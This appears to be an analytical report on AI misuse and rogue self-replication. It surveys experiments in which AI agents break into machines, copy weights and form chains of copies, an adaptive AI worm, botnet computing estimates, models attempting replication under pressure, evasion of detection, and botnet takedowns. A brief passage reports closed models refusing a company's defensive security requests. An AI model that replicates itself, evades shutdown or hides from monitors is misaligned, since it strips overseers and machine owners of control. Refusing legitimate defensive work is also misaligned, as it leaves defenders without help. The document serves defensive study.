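Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is looser than it sounds, because it allows more capability as closed models improve. It would permit the release of an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, despite Astra's results in AISI's tests.

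### The case for using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner says she thinks governments should stop trying to permanently prevent such abilities from spreading. She distinguishes restricting the best current model from restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, so only a few developers can afford it and governments can watch them. But the cost of a fixed ability falls quickly after someone first achieves it. Export controls may limit who can build huge clusters, but in her view they are useless against somebody "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement".

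Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given level of AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

Instead, Toner would treat the period before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They could help power companies improve their defences, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and use the best closed models to build security tools. Delaying open releases would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of what the next models can do.

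Governments and companies tried something like this in early December 2026. US security agencies issued a warning after recent advances in breaking encryption. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand attacks by quantum computers. Zvi remarks in *AI #197* that some new abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. That lead helps only if banks, hospitals and software companies finish the move before the lead runs out.

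The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restricting access delays the spread of models by a few months at most and depends on a single chokepoint. If one discovery made training much cheaper, the restriction would fail all at once, and the damage would be worse in a society that had neglected its other defences. They point out that the internet survived worms through better software and faster repairs, without limits on who could own a computer. Automated tools that find software flaws better than any human have also been free to download for years, and defenders have used them well.

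The comparison with those tools is only partly convincing. A program that finds flaws leaves most of the work to the attacker, while the models in AISI's tests carried out the whole intrusion. Faster repairs can even help attackers. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition that puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

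These works disagree less than their titles suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues say nonproliferation is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to make society more resilient. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly presents adaptation as a complement to controls on what AI can do. Toner supports limited delays but warns that the time available to adapt may be too short if progress is very fast or several threats arrive together.

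Toner also excludes loss of control from the argument. Societies have long adapted to criminals using dangerous tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people. If a single copy could do irreversible harm on its own initiative, preparation would have to be complete before the weights got out. A buffer of four to seven months is therefore much more useful against a wave of ordinary cyberattacks than against the systems that most worry Barnett.

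### Open models, defenders and the power to forbid

Defenders of open release also argue that restrictions take useful tools away from people under attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It turned instead to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model without those restrictions, according to a Japanese news report, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

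Developers could avoid such refusals by checking defenders' identities in advance and giving them a less restricted version. Hendrycks and colleagues propose this kind of access for researchers in sensitive fields, partly because a company can withdraw it from anybody who abuses it. But a hospital that has never heard of the scheme will not be registered with it when an attack begins. A hosted model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the user, as Anthropic's did in June on the government's order. Nobody can withdraw a model that runs on the hospital's own servers, but that also means nobody can withdraw a criminal's copy.

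The remaining objection concerns power. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop disease on a phone with no signal. Open models let them do this without a large company's permission. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, has an interest in the argument, but these users would lose a lot under a broad ban. A rule limited to models with specific dangerous abilities would not affect most of them.

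Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a narrow rule would stay narrow. As models with dangerous abilities became cheaper to build, officials enforcing the rule would need continuing authority over which models and research anyone could publish. They compare this to the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software, when it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of AI controls to say in advance how far they would go.

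This is a fair challenge to Barnett's plan in particular. At first the plan would affect a few companies with enormous data centres. As training became cheaper, governments would have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters or restrict the research that was making it cheaper, and either would affect far more people. Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering those buyers to cloud services. This would make the hardware easier to track, but would give the largest cloud companies more control over who can use it. Governments could limit some of these powers by giving each restriction an end date and requiring new evidence of danger to renew it.

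Political support for a ban on open models is weak. @IT reports that in late July, less than a week after Kimi K3's release, the White House hinted that it might forbid American companies to use Chinese models, accusing Chinese developers of improperly copying American ones. By the end of that week, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, had signed a letter against restricting open ones. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would have bound only American users, because people everywhere else could already download the weights.

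## Judging whether AI copies could live on scattered machines

People who download a model supply the hardware themselves, whereas a replicator has to find its own machines, again and again. To make one new copy, it needs:

- a target machine that it can reach;
- access to that machine, by breaking in or by paying;
- a way to transfer the agent's software and instructions and, in some cases, the weights;
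- hardware able to run the model, unless the model stays elsewhere;
- a new copy that can repeat the whole process.

An agent that succeeds at each of the five steps in 80% of attempts completes the whole sequence only about a third of the time. Testing the steps separately can therefore make working replicators seem closer than they are, although an undetected agent can keep trying.

### Who can switch a replicator off

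The simplest replicators, like the agents in *Personality self-replicators*, call a hosted model, so the company hosting it can refuse their calls if it recognises them. Stolen accounts make them harder to recognise, because their calls seem to come from ordinary customers. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists the use of stolen accounts among the possibilities that worry Anthropic's researchers. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that early agents of this kind will use the leading commercial models, and that later ones will run open models themselves as those improve, so no company could cut them off by refusing calls.

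Agents that rent computers depend on cloud companies and money. A cloud company can close an account quickly once it knows what the account is for, but an agent that gave a false name can open another one elsewhere. Money may limit them more. One suitable chip costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, so a thousand copies with one chip each would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. A copy that earns less than it costs to run will stop when its money runs out, even if no responder finds it.

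Agents that carry their own weights onto hijacked machines have no such bills to pay, and no provider can refuse them service. Responders have to reach the owner of each machine or block the routes the copies use to spread. Some agents fetch the weights from a public download site when they set up a copy, so removing the file there could partly limit their spread. But existing copies could still pass the weights on directly.

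### From separate skills to a chain of copies

In 2025 AISI tested the skills separately with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining resources, copying weights out of a guarded system, setting up copies on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. In 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The models handled cloud companies' websites well but struggled to set up copies and keep access to machines. AISI judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, and cautioned that a model able to do each task might still fail to replicate itself from start to finish.

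Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the whole sequence and published its results in May 2026. An agent on one machine had to break into a second machine and leave a working model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. These rates leave out attempts in which the model refused the task, and counting those as failures lowers the rate for Opus 4.6 to about 72%.

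The rise came from better performance at the ordinary technical work of moving very large files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, not from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 attempts but left a working model there only twice. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 attempts and left a working model in 29.

Both Claude models installed an open-weight Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copying themselves, because their own weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The Qwen models copied their own weights, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts while running on a single data-centre chip. It also made the chain of three copies, which ran across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

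A long chain is much less likely than a single copy. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would succeed on all three targets. Real copies could try again, but at a 6% success rate a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. Whether the population grows depends on how many targets a copy can try before somebody stops it.

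Palisade also made the targets easy to attack. The researchers planted a weakness in each machine, left out layers of defence and gave the agent the target's address. They also left login details where the agent could find them, which real websites rarely do. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, said such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that people are rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI.

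O'Reilly's objection is a good reason not to apply the 81% to real companies. It is a weaker objection to the rise from 6% to 81%, because the older model broke into the same target every time. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable chips that are reachable and easy to break into. Few internet-facing servers have such chips. At the chain's pace of 54 minutes per copy, a population that doubled each time would pass a million in less than a day if it had enough machines. It would probably run out of them long before it reached that number.

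All these agents were following instructions to spread. Palisade distinguishes this ability from propensity, which is whether a system tries to replicate without being told to. The evidence on propensity is mixed. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, but in a separate 2025 experiment that Palisade cites, more than half the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. Propensity hardly matters to somebody clearing up after a criminal's replicator, because the criminal can tell it to spread.

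### A worm that works out its own attacks

Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they use stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., June 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that examines each machine it finds and devises an attack for it. The worm used an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU, with supporting software that supplied technical knowledge the model lacked.

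The researchers built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household-type devices, and gave them weaknesses common in real companies. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, without human direction. On average it gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. Growing from one copy to about 20 in a week means the number of copies doubled about every 1.6 days on average.

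The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Repairing flaws worked against older worms, but it is a weaker defence against this one. When a company repairs one flaw, the worm can look for another, and it may read about a newly announced flaw before the company has installed the repair.

Most of the machines didn't need to run the model. The worm installed it on infected machines that had a GPU, and the other infected machines sent their queries to those. Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it, which is true when several GPU machines are infected. But if responders shut down the GPU machines first, the remaining copies can't plan new attacks until they find another.

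The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide its activity, so a criminal's version might be harder to notice. But they also planted weaknesses in the network for it to find, so the result shows that a small model can sustain this kind of spread but tells us little about how far it would get in a well-maintained company network.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Palisade's replicators needed data-centre chips, and the Toronto worm needed at least a few GPUs. But Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap household devices. Anthropic published their study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October.

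One experiment tested whether a small model could prepare unfamiliar hardware to run a model. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types, ranging from Apple computers to Google's specialised AI chips. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that small models did better at this task when they left notes for later copies, with success rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This bears on the argument that the copies best at surviving take over, because copies with identical weights can still pass on what they have learned, so a population could improve without further training.

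Another experiment tested whether very cheap hardware could run a useful model. The researchers split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, a 1,000-token message takes 43 minutes to write.

The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent on one machine had to find the others, transfer files to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the sequence. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

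GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout the experiment and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2's 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte, so it would need over 250 of the television boxes just to store them. Responders could have ended the experiment's outbreak by switching off GLM-5.2's server, since none of the smaller models that the researchers tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

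The devices also had an open connection that required no login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that this makes their result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents and that the researchers had told the agents to spread. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

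Kurtzer is right that no small model in this study copied itself from one household device to another. But Palisade and the Toronto team had already shown small models breaking into machines and copying themselves on better hardware, so the doubt is specifically about cheap devices.

| Experiment | What the agent copied | Main result | What the researchers made easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, 2025 | Varied by task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well in 15 of 20 groups of tasks | Most skills tested separately |
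| Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 | A different model | 81% of attempts | Known address, planted weakness, no layers of defence |
| Palisade, Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% of attempts; a chain of three copies | The same |
| Guan and colleagues | Itself, with the model only on GPU machines | 62% of a 33-machine network in a week | Planted weaknesses |
| Zhou and Freeman | A much smaller model | All eight devices in four of five trials | No login needed; GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server |

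Zhou and Freeman expect a model of 30 billion weights or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They base this rough estimate, as they call it, on an index of general ability. A small model with the same general score could still be worse at replication, which requires many steps in a row without a serious mistake. Small models could also become good at replication sooner than forecast. In Palisade's tests, the success rate of Claude models jumped from 16% to 81% between two releases three months apart, which a forecast based on steady progress would have missed.

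### What two million hijacked devices could do

Zhou and Freeman also estimated how much computing power a large population of such devices would have. As reported by Tom's Hardware, they took as their model Kimwolf, a botnet that controlled more than two million devices at its peak. If every 15 devices ran one copy of Gemma 4, the botnet would have

2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies.

At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens a second, roughly what 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could produce. One H100 would therefore match about 50,000 television boxes. The fleet would probably be slower than this, because the researchers measured the speed with all the boxes on one local network, and boxes in different homes would take longer to exchange data.

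A criminal could rent the same computing power fairly cheaply. At Palisade's price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour. The main advantage of the hijacked machines is that no cloud company can switch them off.

#### Speed

Conventional worms can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. A replicator on television boxes would spread far more slowly, because the model has to write out every step of its work at 0.39 tokens a second. Zhou and Freeman estimate that preparing a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma 4.

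Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would require about 6,300 years of one agent's work, even at the fastest speed. But new copies would share the work. One copy would grow to 133,000 in about 17 doublings, which would take 50 to 106 days if each copy of Gemma 4 set up one more group of 15 boxes every 71 to 150 hours.

Even the shorter time assumes that every copy finds and breaks into new devices without delay and never loses any. Responders would also have time to act. By the formula for the removal rate, shutting down between 11% and 21% of the copies each day would be enough to shrink the population.

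#### Coordination

A botnet of scattered machines with the combined power of 40 chips is much less useful than 40 chips in one room. McFadyen and colleagues let models use up to 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated company network. The whole botnet could write that many in about half an hour, but one copy would need about eight years. Much of such a budget is text the model reads, which is usually faster than writing, but one copy would still need a month to write even a hundredth of it.

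The copies couldn't simply divide one break-in among themselves, because each step depends on what the previous step revealed. They would do better at large numbers of small, separate jobs, such as writing fraudulent messages. Communication would also be slow, since one copy would need more than eight minutes to write a 200-token instruction to the others.

Each copy would also fail whenever one of its 15 boxes did, unless it had spares. If each box were switched on and reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available at once only 46% of the time. Spare boxes would help, but would reduce the number of copies.

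#### Harm

Botnets already send spam and flood websites with traffic without running a model on every device. An AI botnet of television boxes would be no more powerful for this than an ordinary one of the same size. It would also be far too weak to train a dangerous successor, because forty chips are only 0.4% of the 10,000 at the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, and slow connections between homes would weaken it further.

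Self-replicating AI could also be harder to remove than conventional malware. Zhou and Freeman point out that it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself, whereas malware depends on its author to prepare for them. Copies that survived a partial clean-up could therefore try a different kind of device. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Zhou and Freeman compare one possible form to a "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured machines.

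The estimate applies only to a botnet made entirely of such boxes, and a real one could include better hardware. It could also use ordinary code for routine work and call the model only when something unexpected happened, which would save most of the tokens. Five stolen servers with eight H100s each would match all two million boxes, and they could run a much better model at a useful speed. Responders who want to limit harm should therefore worry more about a few dozen hijacked GPU servers than about a million televisions. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

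### Why METR gave rogue replication lower priority

METR (2024) had asked more generally whether anything would stop such populations from growing large, and found no decisive barrier. Its rogue replication threat model concerns agents that operate outside human control, acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, METR also thought that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down agents running on hidden clusters of machines.

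Finding no decisive barrier does not show that agents would spread. Obstacles like the television boxes can greatly slow a population's growth without being certain to stop it, and several of them together might keep the population small.

METR nevertheless gave lower priority to setting a specific test threshold for rogue replication. It chose to concentrate on the broader abilities to adapt to new circumstances and to work without supervision (general autonomy), which it considered more important to evaluate. This is sensible for an organisation with limited staff, because an agent with those abilities could do harm inside a company without ever copying itself. If an agent lacked them, its ability to replicate might produce only more copies.

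Developers have also given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy at first required stronger safeguards for any model able to replicate autonomously. The company reduced this to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so replication alone no longer holds up a release.

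A developer that measures only general autonomy might miss a sudden improvement in replication, such as the jump from 16% to 81% in Palisade's tests. A direct test of replication before each release would show such a jump, and responders could use the result even if it did not delay the release.

### Amodei's warning of an internet-wide botnet

In September 2026, a month before the Anthropic study, Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a botnet would be much larger than a slow population of television boxes. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few details and seemed to be extrapolating from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents ran on OpenAI's hardware,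 so they never had to find their own computing power.

Several security experts raised cost as an objection. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that ordinary botnets cost little to maintain, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the agents and cut them off, and an attacker who uses an open model has to pay to run it. Lee said this gives defenders a clear means of control that they have never had over a botnet.

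The Toronto worm weakens the second half of that argument, because it ran its model on stolen GPUs and each new infection cost the attacker nothing. But computing power is scarce even when it is stolen. The attacker still needs machines that can run the model, and Anthropic's own estimate suggests that two million cheap devices would provide little computing power.

Network traffic is another constraint, because it can reveal the copies. A replicator that carries its weights has to send files of several gigabytes to new devices, and a model split across many boxes produces constant traffic between them. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers see a trade-off between speed and stealth that favours defenders. Copies that spread faster create more traffic for defenders to notice. The signs would be clearer in an office network than in a home, where a television box that downloads several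 gigabytes in an evening might just be streaming a film.

The internet's many different networks and technologies also make a complete takeover difficult. For this reason, Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, called it nearly impossible and expensive even for AI agents. This diversity is a strong defence against a worm with one fixed attack, but probably a weaker one against agents that can adapt, since the Toronto worm spread across several operating systems and Qwen3.5-9B coped with eight kinds of hardware. Still, a test network of 33 machines is tiny compared with the whole internet.

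Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Axios that persistent swarms of agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. This scenario seems more plausible than a takeover of the whole internet, and would require far fewer copies. Defence would also be easier in one respect, because governments could help those few providers before an attack.

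Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. If it means control of most machines on the internet, none of the experiments comes close to supporting Amodei's prediction. A population of copies that nobody can completely remove is much easier to imagine. Zhou and Freeman advise defenders to make it harder for replicators to spread, but also to prepare for a world in which "they are here to stay".

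## Finding and removing hidden copies

Responders have to recognise a replicator before they can remove it from a television box or a server, and obfuscating its code makes that harder. An attacker can rename everything in a program, encrypt it until it runs, or pad it with instructions that do nothing. Any of these changes can defeat a scanner that looks for a known stretch of code.

A hidden copy still needs the same storage, memory and power as any other copy. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* puts the weights that an agent copied in Palisade's experiment at about 119 gigabytes. Encryption can disguise a file of that size but barely shrinks it. While the model is running, its weights have to be in memory in usable form, and the chip running it uses a lot of power. Sending the weights to another machine also creates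 traffic that defenders can notice.

Small copies are easier to miss. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes or less, which is smaller than many video games. An agent that calls a hosted model leaves only some text files and a stream of requests. Copies that include a large model are the hardest to switch off remotely, but their hardware use makes them the easiest to detect.

### Why no scanner can recognise every virus

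Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. A virus here is a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them.

The proof is by contradiction. If a perfect detector, D, existed, somebody could write a program that runs D on itself, does nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless. D would be wrong in either case, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

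Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question for every program. Evans takes any program, prevents it from changing real files, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program infects something only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

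Strictly, these proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. Evans points out that one could, in theory, simulate every possible state of a real machine. But this is impractical, because a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Cohen showed that every detector gets some virus wrong. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White went further, showing that there is a self-rewriting virus that no detector can recognise perfectly. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains that even responders who have captured a copy of a virus may be unable to build a detector for it that never raises a false alarm.

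All these results concern scanners that never make mistakes. Cohen stressed that a suitable scanner can detect any particular virus, for example by looking for a distinctive first line, although the attacker can then change that line. Scanners that make some mistakes are still useful, and companies already sell them.

The proofs also don't apply to simple measurements of a machine. Cohen's detector has to predict what a program would do, but an inspector can directly check whether a computer holds a 100-gigabyte file or whether its GPU was busy all night, and can measure its memory use, power use and network traffic.

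These measurements can show that a machine is probably running a large model, but not whether the model is authorized. Suppose a million machines in a country run open-weight models legitimately and 1,000 run rogue copies. A test that catches 99% of the rogue copies and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate machines would produce 990 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Responders would have to check about 11 machines for each rogue copy they found. Requiring a second sign, such as contact with a known infected machine, would cut the false alarms to 100 if only 1% of the falsely flagged machines showed it.

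Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about whether watching a program's behaviour can reliably reveal a virus. Cohen concluded that precise detection by behaviour is also impossible, partly because legitimate programs can act like viruses. For example, a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, acts like a virus when it produces a new version of itself. Evans sees no theoretical reason why behavioural detectors could not be perfect. The two positions are compatible if Cohen's detector has to decide whether a program is a virus, while Evans's only has to block forbidden actions as they happen. Deciding what to forbid is then the hard part, especially with AI agents, because copying files, logging in to other machines and starting servers are all part of an administrator's normal work.

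Cohen also warned that an attacker who knows the threshold for an alarm can stay below it. However, staying below it slows a replicator down. If a copy has to send 16 gigabytes to make a successor and can send only one gigabyte a day without being noticed, each successor takes 16 days. Removing a little over 4% of such copies a day would then shrink the population.

### Malware that rewrites itself

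Criminals have altered their code to evade scanners for decades, and language models can now do this for them. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, a program that installs malware, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own source code, and saves the new, obfuscated version. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) lists it among several malware families that use AI while running.

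Moore and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting weakens filters that rely on signatures. But PROMPTFLUX depends on Google for every rewrite, and Google can refuse its requests once it identifies the account. A copy with its own weights could keep rewriting the software around the model without relying on a company, though the weights would remain just as large. Slight changes to the weights would also defeat a scanner that looked for an exact match, so responders would need a looser test, which would raise more false alarms.

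Attackers have since begun to automate more of the attack. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an AI agent whose operator had left one of its servers exposed. The agent compared the code of popular web applications before and after a fix to work out what flaw had been corrected, then wrote and launched an attack. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both steps without a human involved.

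Google's analysts found that current AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. They expect later tools to be stealthier. Current tools are probably also harder to detect than these findings suggest, because investigators are most likely to find careless operators.

### How responders take down a botnet

The usual procedure for a botnet has seven steps:

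1. Identify the software, by capturing a sample and working out what gives it away.
2. Map the infected machines and the way they communicate.
3. Seize the servers and web addresses that control them.
4. Cut off the operators' hosting, payment accounts and other paid services.
5. Notify the owners of infected machines.
6. Clean the machines and repair the flaw that let the attacker in.
7. Watch for the botnet's return.

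Seizing control servers is the most efficient step when it works, because one raid can cut off millions of machines, but it fails when a botnet has no central server. In Sality, a botnet that had been running since 2003, infected computers passed commands directly to one another. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it in 2026 with a sinkhole, which redirects infected machines' communications to computers the defenders control. At the same time, police in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against web addresses linked to the botnet.

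A sinkhole would be less effective against AI copies. An ordinary infected computer does little without commands, but an AI copy that plans its own attacks could carry on alone. Cutting the links between copies would still stop them from sharing stolen passwords or dividing up work, and it would disable a model that runs across several devices.

Cutting off services works well against agents that call a commercial model, but not against copies that run their own weights on hijacked machines, because those copies have no account to close. Help Net Security reports that a botnet used leaked login details to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours, until somebody revoked the access. In other cases, criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A bill that large alerts the company to the break-in, but only after the charges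 have built up.

Notifying owners is slow because usually only the internet provider knows which customer is behind an address. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and similar devices, and found signs of infection from about 96 million internet addresses between 2016 and 2018. This overstates the number of infected devices, since a device's address can change. But the addresses belonged to more than 21,000 networks in 232 countries and territories, so a full clean-up would have needed help from a great many companies. About 87% of the addresses were on home broadband networks, where device owners are rarely experts.

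Some governments may not want to help find hidden copies. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states have strong incentives to build autonomous agents for attacking electricity, fuel and water systems. They argue that losing control of such an agent could be catastrophic because it could copy itself, spread over many machines and use backup communication links. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one. A state that lost control of one might be reluctant to share the technical details other countries needed to find the copies, because that would mean admitting responsibility and revealing a weapon.

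Cleaning also has to happen in the right order. Cohen warned in 1984 that if a system keeps running during removal, a cleaned program can catch the virus again, and the work may never end. He proposed isolating a group of users, cleaning their files and then reconnecting them. If exact detection is impossible, responders can remove more than they need to, such as every file written after the date of the infection. A company with good backups can often wipe a server faster than it can prove the server is clean, but most owners of a television box don't have that option.

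### What four takedowns left behind

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008, checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. Defenders worked out the list and took control of the addresses before the operators could use them. Six years later nearly a million machines were still infected, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied the clean-up and, as Çetin and colleagues note, found no clear effect from national anti-botnet programmes. The clean-up failed to remove every copy, but the surviving copies did little harm without instructions.

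Emotet was malware whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used them to remove the software from infected machines. Very few working copies can have survived. Yet Emotet returned in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version. People with the code and a way to distribute it were still at large.

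Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, but one of them had already published its source code. Other criminals produced their own versions, which attacked more kinds of device, so catching the creators did little to stop the infections. Similarly, arresting one user of an open-weight model would not remove anyone else's copy.

Kimwolf was a newer botnet. According to CyberScoop, its operators abused residential proxy networks, services that route strangers' traffic through home internet connections, to infect devices inside home networks that outsiders could not normally reach. On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient published the flaw that Kimwolf was using, which slowed it somewhat. In March the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the online infrastructure of Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices.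 KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that several new botnets had already copied Kimwolf's method and were competing for the same devices. It also reports that Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May.

| Botnet | What responders removed | What remained | What the remnant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | The operators' means of sending commands | Nearly a million infected machines after six years | Little without new commands |
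| Emotet | Control servers, then the software on infected machines | Criminals with the code; a partner botnet | Rebuild within ten months |
| Mirai | The original authors | Published code; vulnerable devices | Let others start new botnets |
| Kimwolf | Web addresses and servers; later the alleged operator | Vulnerable devices; imitators | Supply devices to rival botnets |

In these cases the number of surviving copies was a poor guide to the remaining danger. Conficker left the most copies and Emotet probably the fewest, but only Emotet returned. The danger depended on whether anybody could still direct the survivors or make new ones. A capable AI copy might do both by itself. A remnant of Conficker's size would then be much more dangerous, and a single surviving copy could rebuild the population without a partner such as TrickBot.

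### What cleared Mirai from people's homes

Çetin and colleagues also measured how quickly people clean infected devices, working with a European internet provider that had several million customers. In an experiment that began in November 2017, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider put the first group in quarantine, which blocked everything except 41 approved websites and showed a page explaining how to remove the infection. It sent the second group only an email and told the third group nothing for 14 days.

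The researchers then watched for signs of infection in several places, including about 300,000 unused internet addresses that should receive no normal traffic. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no sign of Mirai appeared in the following 21 days. They also tracked a business network whose customers received no notice.

If a share s of infections is gone after 14 days and the removal rate is constant, clean-up outpaces any replicator with a doubling time longer than

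14 × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/(1 − s)) days.

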